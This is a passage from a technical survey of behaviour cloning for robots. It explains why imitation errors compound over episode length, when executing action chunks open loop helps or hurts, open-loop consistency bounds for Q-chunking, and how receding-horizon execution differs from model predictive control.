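For more than a decade, theorists accepted the factor T² as unavoidable when cloning without further help from the demonstrator. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of it came from how the analysis measured error. Earlier theorists counted wrong actions per step and then multiplied by T, while Foster, Block and Misra measured how often an episode contains any disagreement with the demonstrator.

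If a policy departs from the demonstrator somewhere in 10% of episodes, the chance that it matches all of 50 recorded demonstrations is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, regardless of the episode length T. A training method that requires a policy to match whole demonstrations will therefore tend to reject it.

If the demonstrator acts deterministically, moving from its states to the policy's also doesn't change the probability that an episode contains at least one disagreement between them, because both runs are identical up to the first disagreement.

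The logarithmic loss makes this work. It is the training objective from the first section with its sign reversed. Summing log-probabilities over an episode gives the log-probability of the demonstrator's whole sequence of choices, so minimising the loss fits entire episodes. A loss that counts wrong actions can do equally well if training finds a policy with no errors on the data, but its guarantee breaks down when training stops slightly short of that, while the guarantee for the logarithmic loss weakens only gradually.

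For a deterministic demonstrator, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{lost reward}\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward for an episode, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. T doesn't appear in the bound. If success is worth 1, training chooses among 1,000 policies and δ is 0.05, then 1,000 demonstrations guarantee a failure rate at most 8.5 percentage points above the demonstrator's. Fifty demonstrations give a bound of 1.7, which is again uninformative because a failure rate can't exceed 1. Real networks allow vastly more than 1,000 policies, so the formula is useful for showing how the need for data scales, not for predicting a success rate.

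T disappears only if the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own, an assumption called *realizability*. The total reward must also not grow with the length of the episode, as when reward is given only for success. Finally, the complexity of the policy must not grow with T, which is a reasonable assumption if one network chooses the action at every step.

| Demonstrator and policy | Demonstrations needed if only success counts | Demonstrations needed if every step earns reward |
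|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, one network for all steps | independent of T | grow with T |
| Deterministic, a separate policy for each step | grow with T | grow with T² |
| Random choices, one network for all steps | independent of T | grow with T² |

The table shows the growth needed to keep the lost reward below a fixed level. Learning is also slower when demonstrators choose at random, for instance between passing a block on the left and on the right. The error then shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many.

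Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure that learns to walk. They varied T from 50 to 500 and scaled the reward to keep its total the same. The gap between the cloned policy and the demonstrator hardly changed. In a task where the policy had to close a series of brackets in the right order, the gap grew with T, but longer sequences in that task also require a more complex policy.

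The demonstrator in the walking test was a small neural network with the same architecture as the learner, so realizability held by design. It isn't guaranteed when the demonstrator is a person with a joystick. For example, a policy that receives a single image can't reproduce a non-Markovian demonstrator, such as one who times a pause. Without realizability, the standard bound for counted errors depends on T again. If even the best available policy disagrees with the demonstrator in one step out of a thousand, the bound on the failure rate for T = 300 includes a term of 0.3 that more data can't remove.

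### Why continuous actions need a different measure

All of these bounds depend on how often two actions are exactly equal, which makes sense for buttons on a game controller but not for joint targets. Targets of 0.5013 and 0.5012 radians are unequal, although the difference is harmless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner sees n noiseless samples of an unknown curve with a slope of at most 1. It can learn the curve to within about 1/n on average, but across all such curves it can't be relied on to match the exact value anywhere. The error rate ε is then 1, and for T = 300 the quadratic bound is 90,000, although the maximum possible value is 300.

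Rounding actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but it introduces small errors that can also grow. An analysis of continuous actions has to account for how far apart two actions are and how that difference affects the robot's motion.

Control theory has a strict definition of a robot that forgets such differences, *exponential incremental input-to-state stability*. Let two runs of the same system start in states $x_1$ and $x'_1$ and receive actions $u_k$ and $u'_k$ at step k. The system is stable in this sense if, for every such pair of runs and every t,

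$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\;\le\;C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\|\;+\;\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|.$$

The constant ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old differences fade. The constant C, which is at least 1 and unrelated to the C of Spencer and colleagues, limits how much a difference can grow before it fades. The first term is what remains of the difference in starting state. The second adds up what remains of each difference in action, with recent ones counting most.

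With C = 2 and ρ = 0.8, two runs that start 3 mm apart and receive the same actions are at most 0.65 mm apart after ten steps. If they start together but their actions differ by 1 mm at every step, the gap never exceeds C/(1 − ρ) = 10 times that difference, or 10 mm. The previous section's one-line model with a = 0.8 is the special case C = 1 and ρ = 0.8.

A robot that meets the definition on its own is *open-loop stable*. The definition can also apply to the robot while a policy controls it, in which case the actions u in the formula are disturbances added to the policy's choices. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that many arms are open-loop stable, because the low-level controller brings two arms that receive the same target positions to nearly the same place.

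Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the robot is stable under the *learned* policy, the error during execution is at most (2 + L)·C/(1 − ρ) times the error on the demonstrations, summed over the episode. Here L is the maximum rate at which the policy's action changes with the state. With the constants above and L = 1, that is a factor of 30 for any T. But the robot may be unstable under a policy copied from a demonstrator, even if the robot itself is stable and the demonstrator keeps it stable.

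### Two robots that look the same in the data

To prove this, Simchowitz and colleagues built two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. At the core of the proof is a state with two coordinates, x and y, and an action with two parts, u and v. With one of the values that their construction allows, the systems are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{System 1:}\quad & x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+0.3y_t+u_t, & y_{t+1}&=-0.3x_t+0.6y_t+v_t,\\ \text{System 2:}\quad & x_{t+1}=-0.95x_t+0.3y_t+u_t, & y_{t+1}&=0.6y_t+v_t.\end{aligned}$$

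Both systems are stable with no action. In system 1, an error in x first grows to about 1.6 times its initial size, but it drives y negative, and the term 0.3y then pulls x back towards zero.

Each system has its own demonstrator, who removes any error in x in a single step. The demonstrator applies u = −1.2x − 0.3y in system 1 and u = 0.95x − 0.3y in system 2, so the corrections for x have opposite signs. But many demonstrations start with x = 0, and x then stays at 0. From these, a learner can observe only that u = −0.3y and that y shrinks by 40% per step, which is the same in both systems.

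A smooth policy that fits this data has the form u = −kx − 0.3y near the origin, where the data leaves k open. Its −0.3y cancels the term that used to pull x back in system 1. What remains is

$$x_{t+1}=(1.2-k)\,x_t\quad\text{in system 1},\qquad x_{t+1}=(-0.95-k)\,x_t\quad\text{in system 2}.$$

These are the combined factors a − k from the previous section. The error shrinks in system 1 only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2, and in system 2 only if k is between −1.95 and 0.05, so no value of k works for both. The best compromise, k = 0.125, multiplies the size of the error by 1.075 per step in either system, which turns 1 mm into 77 mm after 60 steps.

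The first small error in x arises in the half of the episodes that start in a separate region. To reach x = 0 from there, the robot has to cancel an unknown curved function exactly. The learner has to estimate the function from samples, so it misses slightly. These demonstrations don't help it choose k either, because the demonstrator always reaches x = 0 exactly.

Let η be the error on the demonstrator's states that a good learner can reach with n demonstrations. It is a distance, unlike the probability ε. The theorem states that for every learning method that returns a "simple" policy, there is a system in this family on which the execution error is at least a constant times

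$$\min\left\{1.05^{T}\,\eta,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

L again limits how steeply the policy's action changes with the state, and M limits how quickly that slope can change. The second term accounts for policies that avoid the instability by departing from the demonstrated actions, for example by doing nothing, which itself adds error. Without this cap and the constant, an η of 0.001 would reach 1 after 142 steps. If η falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, every 14 extra steps double the number needed to keep 1.05ᵀη at the same level.

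In simulations of this construction, a network trained with squared error got worse at the task during training, even as its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Random actions did better than all the learned policies the researchers tried. They pushed the robot further off course at first, but their effects died out because the system was stable.

### Which policies the result covers

A policy is "simple" if it chooses its action from the current state alone, its average action changes smoothly with the state, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. Smooth deterministic networks qualify, as do policies that add Gaussian noise of a fixed size. The result holds however the policy was learned, including by behaviour cloning or offline reinforcement learning, as long as the learner can't try actions on the robot or ask the demonstrator for more data.

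Dropping any one of the three properties gives the policy a way to cancel the error in this particular construction. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single coordinate that follows $x_{t+1}=\pm r x_t+u_t$, where $r>1$ and the learner doesn't know the sign. A policy with memory can compare two successive states, work out the sign and cancel the error at the next step. A policy that alternates between $u=rx$ and $u=-rx$ needs only a clock, since one of the first two actions must cancel the error. A policy can also choose between these two actions at random with equal probability. The chance that the error survives then halves with each step, but an error that survives is multiplied by $2r$ each time.

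The coin-tossing policy is smooth on average, but its randomness depends on the state. A weaker version of the theorem still applies to a broad class of such policies. Errors can't grow as much, but the execution error falls more slowly than the training error as the number of demonstrations increases.

A network that regresses one action from one image is close to the simple class. A diffusion policy that predicts single actions falls outside it because the spread of its actions can change with the image. A context of two observations adds a little memory. Training may still not find a policy that benefits from this flexibility. Executing actions in chunks also breaks the first property, since the later actions in a chunk don't depend on the current state. Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking prevents exponential error growth when the robot is open-loop stable.

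### When the robot itself is unstable

Memory, randomness, abrupt responses and chunking don't help if the robot is unstable without its demonstrator, as when it balances a pole. For this case, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to 2ᵀη, up to a maximum of 1, that holds for every policy a learner could return. Ten doublings raise an error of 0.001 to about 1.

The proof requires a state with enough dimensions to keep the unknown dynamics hidden, which means at least 52 for T = 300. In one dimension, the methods from the previous paragraphs work even though the system is unstable. The general case requires a change to the data. One option that Zhang and colleagues analyse is to add noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the demonstrations include corrections.

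### From the worst case to a real arm

These theorems establish that bad systems exist, but not that a given arm with a given task is one of them. The stable construction relies in part on the learner not knowing the dynamics, since a learner that knew which of the two systems it faced could choose a suitable k. With real robots, this ignorance is only partial. Engineers know a lot about how an arm follows its commands, though much less about how a cloth folds or a peg slips.

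The second feature is that the demonstrations contain no sideways error, whereas human demonstrations contain some. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator's states are spread out enough in every direction, plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth, even on a robot that is unstable by itself. The execution error then grows at most in proportion to T times the training error, with constants that depend on the number of dimensions and on how stable the robot is under the demonstrator's control. Small wobbles in a teleoperated reach may provide that spread in free space, but are unlikely to provide it around a failed grasp, which skilled operators seldom produce.

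Goyal's measurements also don't fit either theorem well. Stable moments were rare, so the assumption of an open-loop stable robot fails for much of the contact with objects, even if the arm alone satisfies it. Yet in many open-loop moments the error didn't even double within the 24-step window, whereas growth of 5% per step would have more than tripled it. Exponential growth over 300 steps would also require the growth to continue, but the early rise Goyal measured soon levelled off.

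The walking test supports the same conclusion, since Walker2d has continuous actions and its errors didn't increase with T. But the test is weak evidence about robot arms. Spencer and colleagues found that the usual simulated benchmarks for imitation learning are so easy that plain cloning solves them when the network is large enough, and concluded that they can't reveal the compounding seen in practice.

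A more telling experiment, by Zeng and colleagues, comes close to the theorem's assumptions. They wrote a deterministic program that assembles simulated furniture, choosing each action from the current state alone. Policies cloned from this program did best when they replanned at every step, while policies cloned from human demonstrations of the same task did best with some open-loop execution. If exponential compounding were the main weakness of closed-loop rollouts, the policies cloned from the program should have shown it too.

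*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) raises another objection to the idea that a policy accumulates more error simply because it makes more decisions. It cites the finding by Lazzati and colleagues that a *delayed policy*, which chooses one action at every step but from an observation several steps old, can match a chunked policy on human data. The delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary closed-loop one, so fewer queries can't be the whole reason that chunks help. Replacing T with the number of queries, T/s, in the quadratic bound is also unjustified, because the cost in that bound builds up over every step the robot spends off course, whether or not the policy is queried there.

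## When open-loop chunks limit compounding error and when they add to it

While a robot executes a chunk open loop, the policy cannot respond to new observations for s steps. If errors shrink on their own during those steps, the lack of feedback limits the damage a badly trained policy can do. If errors grow, or if something happens that requires a response, the lack of feedback makes matters worse. Theorists have analyzed both cases.

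### Why a long enough chunk is safe on a stable robot

The two systems from the previous section show the effect. System 1 is stable with no action. Suppose the robot is system 1, but the learner has wrongly copied the demonstrator of system 2, who applies u = 0.95x − 0.3y and leaves y alone. In system 1 this correction has the wrong sign:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + 0.3y_t + (0.95x_t - 0.3y_t) = 2.15\,x_t.$$

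With a query at every step, an error of 1 mm exceeds two metres after ten steps.

When the same policy plans in chunks, it plans for system 2, where the first move would remove the error completely, so the later moves contain no correction. In system 1, that first move raises the error to 2.15 mm. The error peaks at about 3.1 mm at the seventh step, then fades because system 1 settles without feedback, falling to 0.94 mm after 30 steps and 0.43 mm after 40. A robot that executes 40 actions per query therefore more than halves its error with each chunk, even though every chunk begins with a move in the wrong direction. With only ten actions per query, the error triples from one chunk to the next.

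Zhang and colleagues prove a general version under three assumptions. First, the robot, including its low-level controller, is incrementally stable without the policy, with the constants C and ρ defined in the previous section. Second, the policy's action changes at most L times as fast as the state. Third, each chunk is a plan that such a policy would carry out on some system that it keeps stable. This system can differ from the real robot, as in the example.

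The proof compares two runs that are a distance D apart when a chunk begins. The robot's own stability reduces this gap to at most $C\rho^s D$ by the end of the chunk. But the two runs also receive different chunks, because the policy saw different states. The planned runs converge, so the actions i steps into the chunk differ by at most $LC\rho^i D$. Each difference in action shifts the robot, and that shift has s − 1 − i steps left to fade, which leaves at most $LC^2\rho^{s-1}D$. There are s actions, so

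$$\text{gap after the chunk}\;\le\;\left(C\rho^{s} + LC^2 s\rho^{s-1}\right)D\;\le\;(1+L)\,C^2\,s\,\rho^{s-1}\,D.$$

The factor s grows slowly and the power of ρ shrinks exponentially, so a long enough chunk brings the right-hand side below D. Leaving aside the factor s, the condition has the form

$$s \;\ge\; \frac{\log \kappa}{\log(1/\rho)},$$

where κ collects the smoothness and stability constants L and C. For κ = 10, this gives 11 steps if ρ = 0.8 and 45 steps if ρ = 0.95. The required length grows only with the logarithm of κ, but it rises steeply as ρ approaches 1.

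With C = 2, L = 1 and ρ = 0.8, κ is 8 and the short formula gives a chunk length of 10 steps, but because of the factor s, the full expression falls below 1 only at 25 steps. Many of the policies in the first section execute 5 to 16 actions per query, too few to satisfy the guarantee with these constants. The theorem gives only a sufficient length, so a particular robot may stabilize with shorter chunks.

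Once the chunks are long enough, the execution error is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, with both measured as sums of squared distances over the episode. The constant depends on L, C and ρ but not on the episode length T. The robot has to execute the chunks open loop to avoid the exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues. A policy that predicts sixteen actions and executes only the first still reacts to the current state at every step, so the lower bound applies to it.

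### Tests on stable and unstable robots

Zhang and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated system with six state coordinates, built like the two systems above. It was stable both without feedback and under its demonstrator. They recorded 100 demonstrations of 64 steps and trained networks that differed only in whether they predicted 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 actions. When the policies ran, the single-action policy's error grew exponentially, and chunking reduced this growth. A poor fit to the demonstrations can't explain the difference, because every network had a training error of at most one millionth.

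The second test used tool hanging, the precise robomimic task from Goyal's measurements. Human demonstrations contain pauses and other habits that could favour chunks, so the researchers replaced the human with a policy trained on the task's full state. They switched off the policy's randomness, so that the current state determined every action, and recorded 50 or 100 of its successful runs. They then cloned this policy with prediction horizons of 4, 8, 16 and 32 and ran each clone with execution horizons from 1 up to the full chunk. For each setting they trained three networks and ran each one 50 times.

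Executing a few more actions per query raised success sharply at every prediction horizon. Predicting more actions without executing them helped less, and with 50 demonstrations the benefit was hard to see. Success fell at the longest open-loop stretches. At 20 actions a second, a robot executing a chunk of 32 actions open loop goes 1.6 seconds without a new observation.

The experiment shows that chunks can help even when the demonstrator has no memory and the policy observes the full state. This result conflicts with the furniture experiment by Zeng and colleagues, in which policies cloned from a memoryless program did best when they replanned at every step. The two studies used different tasks and demonstrators, and tool hanging leaves little room for error. Removing human habits from the data is evidently not enough to determine whether executing chunks or replanning at every step works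 better.

Chunking greatly worsened performance in the third test, on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The runner is unstable without feedback, so errors grow during a chunk instead of fading. No chunk length satisfies the threshold here, because log(1/ρ) reaches zero at ρ = 1.

Zhang and colleagues argue that many arms are stable without feedback from the policy. Their argument depends on *end-effector position control*, in which the policy outputs target positions for the gripper and a faster controller tracks them. The same arm might be unstable under raw motor commands.

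The argument covers the gripper but not the objects it touches, and Goyal's measurements suggest that the assumption often fails around contact. The assumption also fails when software adds displacements to the arm's measured position. Two arms that start 3 mm apart and receive the same displacements stay 3 mm apart, so ρ = 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Fewer decisions or older observations

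Lazzati and colleagues make a weaker assumption that includes this case. The robot's dynamics need not shrink an error, but they must not enlarge it on their own. Two states that receive the same action move no further apart, and changing the action shifts the next state by at most the size of that change. The policy's actions in any two states also differ by no more than the states do. The dynamics are deterministic, and ε is the policy's average error on the states the demonstrator visits.

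In their worst case, the demonstrator always moves straight ahead. The learned policy also moves the robot ahead, but at each step it adds a sideways drift equal to ε plus the robot's current distance from the demonstrated states. A robot that starts a step at distance e therefore ends it at distance 2e + ε. Starting from zero, the error grows to ε, 3ε, 7ε and, after t steps, $(2^t-1)\varepsilon$. In the one-line model from earlier, this policy has a = 1 and k = −1, so it pushes the robot away from the path as strongly as the assumptions allow.

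With chunks, the policy sees its own drift less often. During the first chunk of s actions it still sees a state with no error, so each action drifts by only ε and the chunk ends sε off course. The second chunk starts from that state, and each of its actions drifts by sε + ε. Every chunk multiplies the error by s + 1 and adds sε, which gives $((s+1)^i-1)\varepsilon$ after i chunks. Summed over the episode, the lost reward is of the order of

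$$2^T\varepsilon \;\text{ for single actions}, \qquad (s+1)^{T/s}\,\varepsilon \;\text{ for chunks of } s \text{ actions.}$$

For T = 100, ε is multiplied by about 10³⁰ for single actions, 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for chunks of 10 actions and 2,601 for chunks of 50. The drifting policy shows that these rates can't be improved in general.

The usual explanation for this improvement is that a chunked policy makes T/s decisions instead of T. Lazzati and colleagues reject it because a delayed policy, which still decides at every step, obtains the same bound. If the delay is k steps, its error follows

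$$e_{t+1}\;\le\; e_t + e_{t-k} + \varepsilon.$$

The term $e_{t-k}$ appears where the single-action case has its second $e_t$. An older observation was made when the robot had drifted less, so it resembles the demonstrations more closely. The table shows the drifting policy for ε = 1 mm.

| Steps | New observation at every step | Chunks of 10 | Delay of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm |
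| 20 | about 1 km | 120 mm | 65 mm |
| 30 | about 1,070 km | 1,330 mm | 340 mm |

The delayed policy does slightly better here, even though its observation is always ten steps old, while actions in a chunk of ten rely on an observation that is zero to nine steps old.

These distances are unrealistic for a real arm, and they depend on a policy that doubles its error at every step. The command format matters as much as the chunk length. If the policy outputs absolute positions and the arm reaches each one, the robot's next position is simply the action and does not depend on its old position. A single-action policy then adds at most ε of error per step, and a chunked policy adds at most ε per chunk. The total loss is of the order of T²ε for single actions and T²ε/s for chunks of s actions, so chunking still helps, but by a factor of s rather than exponentially. For T = 100, the multiplier on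 ε is 10,000 for single actions, 1,000 for chunks of 10 and 200 for chunks of 50.

To check their assumption about the dynamics, the researchers examined a recorded demonstration of the robomimic task in which an arm fits a square nut. The gripper's next position was close to its position three steps earlier plus the displacement commanded at that earlier step. This lag arises because the low-level controller runs 500 times a second and the policy acts 20 times a second, which leaves 25 controller steps per action, often too few to finish a movement. The prediction was inaccurate mainly where the gripper interacted with objects. This supports the assumption for free motion, but the evidence comes from one recording and covers only the gripper's position.

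The theorem also requires the policy to predict late actions in a chunk as accurately as early ones, so that ε is small throughout. In a deterministic world, this is possible in principle because the first image determines everything that follows, including the demonstrator's action ten steps later. If something random happens during those ten steps, even a perfect learner can't meet the condition.

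### A gust in the middle of a chunk

*Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking Policies* (Li, 2026) describes a robot that the wind blows left or right at random. The robot must steer the opposite way, and a wrong response ends the episode. If a gust strikes once every ten steps, just after the first action of each chunk, a policy that receives a new image at every step sees each gust and steers correctly.

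A policy that executes chunks of ten actions has to choose its steering move before the gust arrives, so whichever way it steers, it is wrong half the time. In an episode of 100 steps with ten gusts, the robot stays on course with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. More data or a larger network can't improve this, because no fixed sequence works for both gust directions. A network that averages the demonstrations does even worse, since it steers neither way and fails every time. A policy whose observations are even one step old has the same problem, because it has to choose its steering move from an image taken before the gust.

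The demonstrations don't reveal the problem because the operator saw every gust and corrected for it, so every recording ends in success. The operator moved right only when the wind blew the robot left. Half of the recordings contain a move to the right, and all of those succeeded, so a learner could wrongly conclude that a chunk with a move to the right always works. Li calls the resulting error *open-loop bias*. The recorded actions were responses to events, and the same actions have a different result when the robot executes them regardless of events.

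### Open-loop consistency

Li, Park and Levine (2025) quantify this difference in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*. They study *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward will follow an action in a given state and picks the action with the highest estimate. With chunks, each estimate applies to a sequence of H actions.

Take all recordings that pass through a state $x_t$ and continue with a particular chunk. They give a distribution over the state i steps later, which can be written $P_{\text{data}}$. Executing the same actions open loop from $x_t$ gives another distribution, $P_{\text{open}}$. The data are *strongly open-loop consistent* to within ω if, for every recorded state and chunk,

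$$D_{TV}\big(P_{\text{open}}(x_{t+i}),\;P_{\text{data}}(x_{t+i})\big)\;\le\;\omega\qquad\text{for } i = 1,\dots,H.$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the gust example, the robot is still on course after the chunk in all the recordings but in only half of the open-loop runs, so ω = 0.5. In a deterministic world with a fully visible state, replaying the actions reproduces the recording and ω = 0. Weak consistency is a looser condition that requires the states and actions to match only on average over the chunks in the data, so single chunks may be far off.

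Weak consistency is enough to bound the loss from cloning. Suppose an optimal policy supplies the demonstrations, a learner copies the distribution of its chunks exactly, and the robot executes each chunk in full. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and a reward j steps ahead counts $\gamma^j$ as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Compared with the optimal policy, the robot loses at most

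$$\frac{\gamma\,\omega}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-(1-\omega)\gamma^{H}\big)}.$$

| ω | Largest loss for H = 10 | Largest loss for H = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 out of 100 | 0.3 out of 100 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 out of 100 | 2.5 out of 100 |
| 0.5 | 90.4 out of 100 | 71.0 out of 100 |

The gust example reaches this limit, so the bound is not an overestimate for worlds of this kind. If every step on course earns a reward of 1 and a wrong response ends all further reward, a policy that responds to each gust collects 100, while the robot with chunks of ten collects 9.6.

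Long chunks look better in the table only because it holds ω fixed. A robot that executes 50 actions per chunk has fewer chunks in which to go wrong, but random disturbances have more time to occur during each one, so ω will usually be larger for 50 actions than for 10. In a task where little can happen unseen, such as moving an arm through empty space, ω may stay near zero for both lengths.

### A lucky success in the data

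Q-learning has a further risk because it searches for the chunk with the highest estimated value. Suppose that, in 1,000 recordings from the same starting point, an operator takes a safe route 900 times and succeeds in 90% of those recordings. In the other 100, the operator drives the robot to a door to try a shortcut. The door happens to be open ten times, and the robot goes through and succeeds. The other 90 times, the operator turns the robot round.

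The chunk "approach the door and go through" appears in ten recordings, and all ten succeeded. Q-learning therefore estimates its success rate at 100%, above the safe route's 90%, and the resulting policy always selects it. But when the robot executes the chunk open loop, it succeeds only if the door is open, which is one time in ten.

These data are weakly consistent to within about 2%, because the misleading chunk makes up only 1% of the recordings. For that chunk alone, however, the distance is 0.9. Li and colleagues prove that with weak consistency alone, the learned policy can lose almost half of the maximum reward, however small ω is. With strong consistency, the loss is at most

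$$\frac{3\,\omega}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^H)},$$

provided that the data contain the optimal behaviour and that the optimal policy's own data are strongly consistent too. For ω = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the bound is about 3.1 out of 100. The rest of the data can be as poor as they like, since the learner needs only to find the good chunks among them.

Lucky chunks are less of a problem for a cloned policy because it reproduces actions about as often as they occur in the data. It would try the door in a tenth of its attempts and the full shortcut in only a hundredth. Cloning does not help with the gust, where half the recorded chunks contain a move to the right and the policy fails by reproducing them faithfully.

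### When executing only the first action repairs the bias

A robot can use a policy trained on long chunks and still observe its surroundings at every step if it executes only the first action of each chunk and discards the rest. This fully solves the problem in the gust example. The robot takes the first action before the gust, and its next observation shows which way the wind blew. If the training data includes recordings that start from that moment, they also provide the correct response.

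Li and colleagues give conditions under which this works in general. They score a recording by its reward during the chunk plus the best reward still obtainable afterwards. Let $\theta_H$ be the largest difference in score between recordings that share a state and a full chunk. Let $\theta_1$ be the largest difference between recordings by the same operator, or from the same scripted program, that share a state and only the first action. If the recordings include those of an optimal policy, executing only the first action loses at most

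$$\frac{\theta_1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\,\theta_H}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^H)}.$$

In the gust example, every recording has the same score, so both differences are zero and the robot loses nothing. Executing full chunks from the same policy still loses 90 out of 100.

The door is a harder case. All recordings of the full shortcut end equally well, so $\theta_H$ can be small. But recordings that begin with an approach to the door differ, because some go through it and others turn back. A robot that executes one action at a time will still walk to the door. If the door is closed, the robot can turn round, so it loses time on the detour but can still complete the task. If it returns to where it started, it may walk to the door again based on the same estimate. The factor 1/(1 − γ) in front of $\theta_1$ allows for such repeated losses.

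On data with strong open-loop consistency, the guarantee for executing single actions is weaker than the one for executing full chunks. The bound for full chunks is $3\omega/((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^H))$, and the bound for single actions is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. In the worst case, any small flaw in a chunk lies in its first action, so a robot that executes only first actions repeats the flaw at every step. Frequent replanning is most valuable when the recorded actions include responses to chance events, and it has no such advantage when those actions would have worked open loop.

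These results assume that the learner has found the best chunks the data support. They leave out the errors a network makes in unfamiliar states, which are the main subject of the theorems by Zhang and colleagues and by Lazzati and colleagues. A cloned policy on a real arm faces both those errors and the problem these results analyse.

Li tested shorter execution on six difficult simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, solving button puzzles and walking a humanoid through a maze. With the same Q-learning policies, executing only the first part of each chunk raised the average score from 25 to 36 out of 100. The score rose from 48 to 80 in the largest maze, but the increase from 20 to 27 on the three-cube task was well within the measurement uncertainty. A variant that used long chunks to estimate reward but trained the policy to output only short ones averaged 82. Shortening execution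 alone therefore achieved only a small part of the possible gain, because the policy still had to learn to predict long chunks.

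## How receding-horizon execution fails

Control engineers have long used receding-horizon execution in *model predictive control* (MPC), and Chi and colleagues took the term "receding horizon control" from a 1988 paper in that field. Under certain conditions, engineers can prove that MPC brings a robot to its goal. But the proofs depend on how MPC chooses its plans, and a cloned policy chooses its chunks differently.

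### What model predictive control guarantees

An MPC controller needs a model of the robot, an objective to minimise and a set of limits. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a cart that drives towards a target near a wall. The objective combines distance from the target, speed and acceleration over the next N steps. The limits are a maximum acceleration and a safe distance from the wall. At every step, the controller measures the cart and the wall, uses the model to search for the sequence of accelerations that minimises the objective within the limits, and applies only the first acceleration.

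This search is the basis of the guarantee. Take the earlier peg, 8 mm to the side of its hole. Suppose it can move at most 4 mm per step, and each step costs as much as the gap at its start. The cheapest plan takes the gap from 8 to 4 to 0 mm and costs 8 + 4 = 12. After the first move, the rest of this plan is still available at a cost of 4. The controller can extend it by a step in which the peg stays over the hole, which costs nothing. The new plan is the cheapest one available, so it can't cost more than 4. In general,

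$$V(x_{t+1})\;\le\;V(x_t)-\ell(x_t,a_t),$$

where V(x) is the cost of the best plan from state x, and ℓ is the cost of the step just taken. V can't fall below zero, so the cost per step has to shrink towards zero, and the gap shrinks with it. Engineers call a quantity like V, which keeps falling until the robot reaches its goal, a *Lyapunov function*.

The argument fails if the old plan ends in a state where the robot has no permitted next step. The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) therefore requires every plan to end in a set of states that the controller can keep the robot in. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) gives conditions under which a controller doesn't need this rule. The plan must look far enough ahead, the robot must start in a certain region around the goal, and V must fall at each step by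 at least a fixed fraction of the step's cost.

Even with a cost and a model, replanning can come too late. A cart that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at no more than 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop. Lee points out that if only 0.15 metres remain, no plan can keep the safe distance. The basic proof also assumes an accurate model. To get a guarantee against disturbances, engineers have to build a bound on those disturbances into the plan rather than just replan more often.

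A cloned policy samples a chunk that resembles what demonstrators did after similar images. It has no cost to minimise, so the robot executes the new chunk even if the rest of the old one was better. An MPC controller with an accurate model switches routes only if the new route costs no more than finishing the old one, and V still falls at every step, so unlike a cloned policy, it can't alternate between two routes forever. MPC also usually applies one action per plan, whereas cloned policies often execute eight or even fifty, as Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) observe in *Bidirectional Decoding*.

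The guarantee carries over in the linear example from the first section, where a perfectly trained policy that replans at every step acts exactly as the demonstrator would and is therefore as stable. Chi and colleagues note that if the robot or the demonstrator is nonlinear, future actions can be much harder to predict, and several futures may fit the same observation.

### The next image comes too late

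*REACT* (2026) tested ways of running the VLA π0.5 when the scene changes during a chunk. In one task, a robot had to pour rice into a vessel and stop at a mark. The policy predicted 50 actions per query and the robot executed all of them, which takes 1.7 seconds at 30 actions a second. The last image before the overfill shows rice below the mark, so the policy predicts a chunk that keeps the container tilted, and the level passes the mark partway through. By the next image, the vessel holds too much rice, and later actions cannot remove the excess. The robot succeeded in 3% of attempts.

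When a bowl suddenly moved during a stacking task, the arm similarly continued to the bowl's old position before correcting. In a third test, the robot had to click a mouse when a signal on a screen turned green. It took 1,505 milliseconds on average with s = 50 and 768 with s = 10, while people steering the robot took 705. If the signal appears at a random moment, the robot doesn't see it until the next image, which is half a chunk later on average. This delay is 830 milliseconds for s = 50 and 170 for s = 10, which accounts for most of the difference between the two settings.

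Long chunks can also fail when nothing outside the robot changes. *When to Switch* (2026) found that prediction errors within chunks peak at transitions between parts of a task, and that these peaks grow with the prediction horizon. For example, if a chunk moves from reaching to grasping a few actions too early, the fingers close in front of the object and the robot lifts an empty gripper. Training a VLA to predict the time of the transition as well as the actions made longer chunks more reliable. With chunks twice as long, the VLA succeeded more often than other recent VLAs, and with chunks four times as long it remained competitive.

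### The new image leads to a worse chunk

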